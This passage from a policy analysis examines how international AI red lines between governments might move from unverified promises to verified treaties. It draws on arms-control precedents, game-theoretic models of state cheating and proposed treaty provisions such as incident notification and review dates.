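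The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82 and New START 56.84. The highest score is 58.69, for New START's 1991 predecessor, so even the best-verified treaties are far from the top of the scale. Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, though there are many exceptions. The researchers think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand strict verification and equal ability to insist on it, while treaties among many states tend to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

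These scores measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what happens. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, yet the treaty keeps its high score. The Antarctic Treaty's score of 17.35, lower than the biological convention's, is hard to defend because the treaty lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time. A score three times as high also doesn't mean that a cheater is three times as likely to get caught. The comparison shows how much governments would have to add to an agreement like the biological convention to make it resemble New START.

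For AI, Miars and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and agreed triggers sooner than deep access to models or training data. If they are right, verification is more likely to develop gradually from an unverified agreement than to be complete from the start.

### Secrets and political will

Each added verification measure can also expose a country's secrets, according to the War on the Rocks article. The article's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic records and details of the training itself. These could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI helps the monitor catch violations, but also infer secrets from harmless-looking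 records, including records collected years before. If the inspected country then limits what it hands over, more uncertainty remains, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that to demand more access.

The article's remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, in a way that lets the inspected country confirm what the monitor collected and kept. No one yet knows whether this would work against a hostile state. A promise without verification avoids the problem, which is partly why governments find such promises easy to make and hard to strengthen.

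An article in the German IPG-Journal argues that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to verification than technical difficulty. Physical weapons were not easy to verify either. The United States and Russia never opened their whole nuclear arsenals to each other, but after decades of negotiation they agreed to exchange data and inspect part of them. The article also cites Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which offered its source code for examination in Europe. Many European governments still rejected its 5G equipment for political reasons.

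Huawei is a weaker example than the test ban, because governments also had technical reasons to doubt the company. The British body that oversaw the examination of its equipment said in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. On the test ban, Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors could detect nuclear tests above one kiloton with high probability, far better than anyone could in 1963. Yet the US Senate had rejected the full ban in 1999, and the United States still hasn't ratified it.

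The War on the Rocks article concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The IPG-Journal article says the biggest problem is that governments have not agreed on which AI technologies and uses are unacceptable. If so, negotiating a red line would be useful even before anyone can check compliance, provided the result clearly states what is unacceptable.

### RAND's model of two rivals

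RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) examines when rivals can restrain themselves without directly seeing what the other does. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon modeled two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each state first chooses how much to oversee its own AI industry beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it complies with the two states' agreement to hold back, races openly or cheats in secret.

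Sytsma and Moon find that fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater expects to suffer from the catastrophe too. It does not deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first, unless the state also expects to get caught. The compliance condition used for governments and companies helps to show why. Let *r* be the amount by which cheating raises the chance of a catastrophe, and *C* the cheater's own loss if it happens. Cheating doesn't pay when

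rC + pL > g.

Suppose the gain *g* is 10 and the loss *C* is 1,000. A reckless experiment that raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points has an expected loss of 20, so the state has reason to avoid it even if nobody is watching. A secret program that looks fairly safe and raises the chance by only a tenth of a point has an expected loss of 1, so detection and punishment would have to add another 9 to offset the gain. These figures are invented, and governments may well underestimate the risk *r* when they want to win.

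The model also implies that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because there is less time left to punish a cheater. If punishment would reduce the cheater's payoff by 2 a month and the chance of detection is one half, the expected loss is 12 with a year to go and 6 with six months to go. RAND therefore recommends finding penalties and rewards that would still matter after AGI arrives, for example by tying a state's later benefits to its earlier conduct.

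*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a pause in frontier development. In its model, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly with a leader that has paused. But countries keep installing chips during the pause, so two years into it, catching up would take less than six months. With Gan's example figures, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs and calls the calibration illustrative, and a ban on particular behavior would not necessarily work the same way. Still, countries that sign an AI ban now and plan to add verification later may have much less time to do so than the 68 years between the two chemical weapons agreements.

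RAND argues that domestic oversight has to come first, because a state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they comply. Registers of large computing clusters, licenses, audits and incident reports would supply the evidence that inspectors later need. But each state may hesitate to set these up if it doubts that the other will do the same, and the two can remain without an agreement even though both would prefer one. RAND suggests helping a rival with the burden of transparency, since the state that finds it harder limits what the two can achieve.

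A practical way to tell a first step from a substitute is to check whether governments follow the red line with laws that create such records. Those laws make later verification easier, whereas inspectors who arrive ten years after a declaration alone will have nothing to work from.

### A path in six stages

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how unverified promises might lead to a verified treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival.

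In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders jointly promise to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin research on verification. In the second, they set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of very large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of monitoring chips. In the fourth, the formal agreement takes effect. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The last two stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

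Scher and colleagues call this outline a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It has no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so governments could stop after the opening declaration, as critics fear. Scher and colleagues also warn that delay may make verification harder, for example because chips spread to more places.

Even if governments completed every stage, they would be verifying chips and research, but not most of the conduct they had originally promised to avoid. Some red lines may therefore lead to a verified limit on something else.

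The Institute for Progress proposed in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Doing both at once seems wiser than leaving verification for later, and it would also give engineers something to test while diplomats negotiate the wording.

### Design choices that could limit the harm

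Governments that sign an unverified red line can design it to reduce false assurance and make later verification more likely. Most of the useful provisions have precedents, though few of those precedents involve AI.

| Provision | Precedent | What would be new for an AI red line |
|---|---|---|
| An open statement that nobody can verify the ban | American officials' testimony on the Biological Weapons Convention | Putting the statement in the agreement itself |
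| A consultation clause | The biological convention and the 1974 limit on nuclear tests | An allowance for occasional failures by AI models |
| Incident notification | US–Soviet agreement of 1971 and the nuclear accident convention of 1986 | An agreed list of AI incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | National laws and the UN convention against corruption | A binding duty that also covers military laboratories |
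| A review date | Five-yearly reviews of the nuclear non-proliferation and biological treaties | A shorter interval and a scheduled decision on verification |

The open statement could be a single sentence saying that a signature is not evidence of compliance and that members will keep up their own defenses. A president who wanted to cut those defenses would then have to justify going against a text he had signed. But people follow norms partly because they believe others do, and the sentence would remind them that others might be cheating. For a ban on biological weapons work, where misplaced trust could be disastrous, the honesty is probably worth that risk.

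A consultation clause works better if it allows for accidents. When the superpowers negotiated the 150-kiloton limit, the Soviet side pointed out that a bomb might be stronger than its designers predicted. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the two governments agreed not to count one or two unintended breaches a year as violations, though the other side could investigate them. AI developers have the same difficulty, because a model that refuses nearly every dangerous request will occasionally answer one. Without some allowance, every successful jailbreak could lead to an accusation against a state. But a government could also pass off deliberate violations as accidents, so the allowance would have to be small, and it would suit public models better than secret ones.

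The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accidental nuclear explosion that could create a risk of war. In 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for more than two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which covers radioactive releases that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The US–China channel on AI could use a similarly specific list of incidents to report.

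Whistleblower protection has the weakest precedent in arms control. The UN convention against corruption asks states only to consider protecting people who report offenses, and California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers. MIRI's draft treaty would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. An engineer at a company can at least take her employer to court, while one in a state laboratory may have to appeal to the government that ordered the violation. Member states might therefore let her report to an international body as well. A closed state would probably refuse to accept such a rule, or sign and ignore it.

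The review date most directly affects whether an unverified ban becomes permanent. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years because AI changes quickly, and say that even this may be too long. But regular meetings are not enough, as the biological convention shows, and neither is a promise to continue. The 1963 treaty included a pledge to work toward a complete test ban, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, but governments took 33 years to sign one.

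The agreement might be improved by setting a date by which members must vote on a specific verification plan, which engineers would prepare and test before the vote. Having the agreement expire if the vote failed would put more pressure on governments, but a treaty can run out with nothing to replace it, as New START did. It would be safer to keep the ban in force and require every government that voted no to publish its reasons. Others could then see whether it objected to the verification technique, the loss of secrets or the ban itself.
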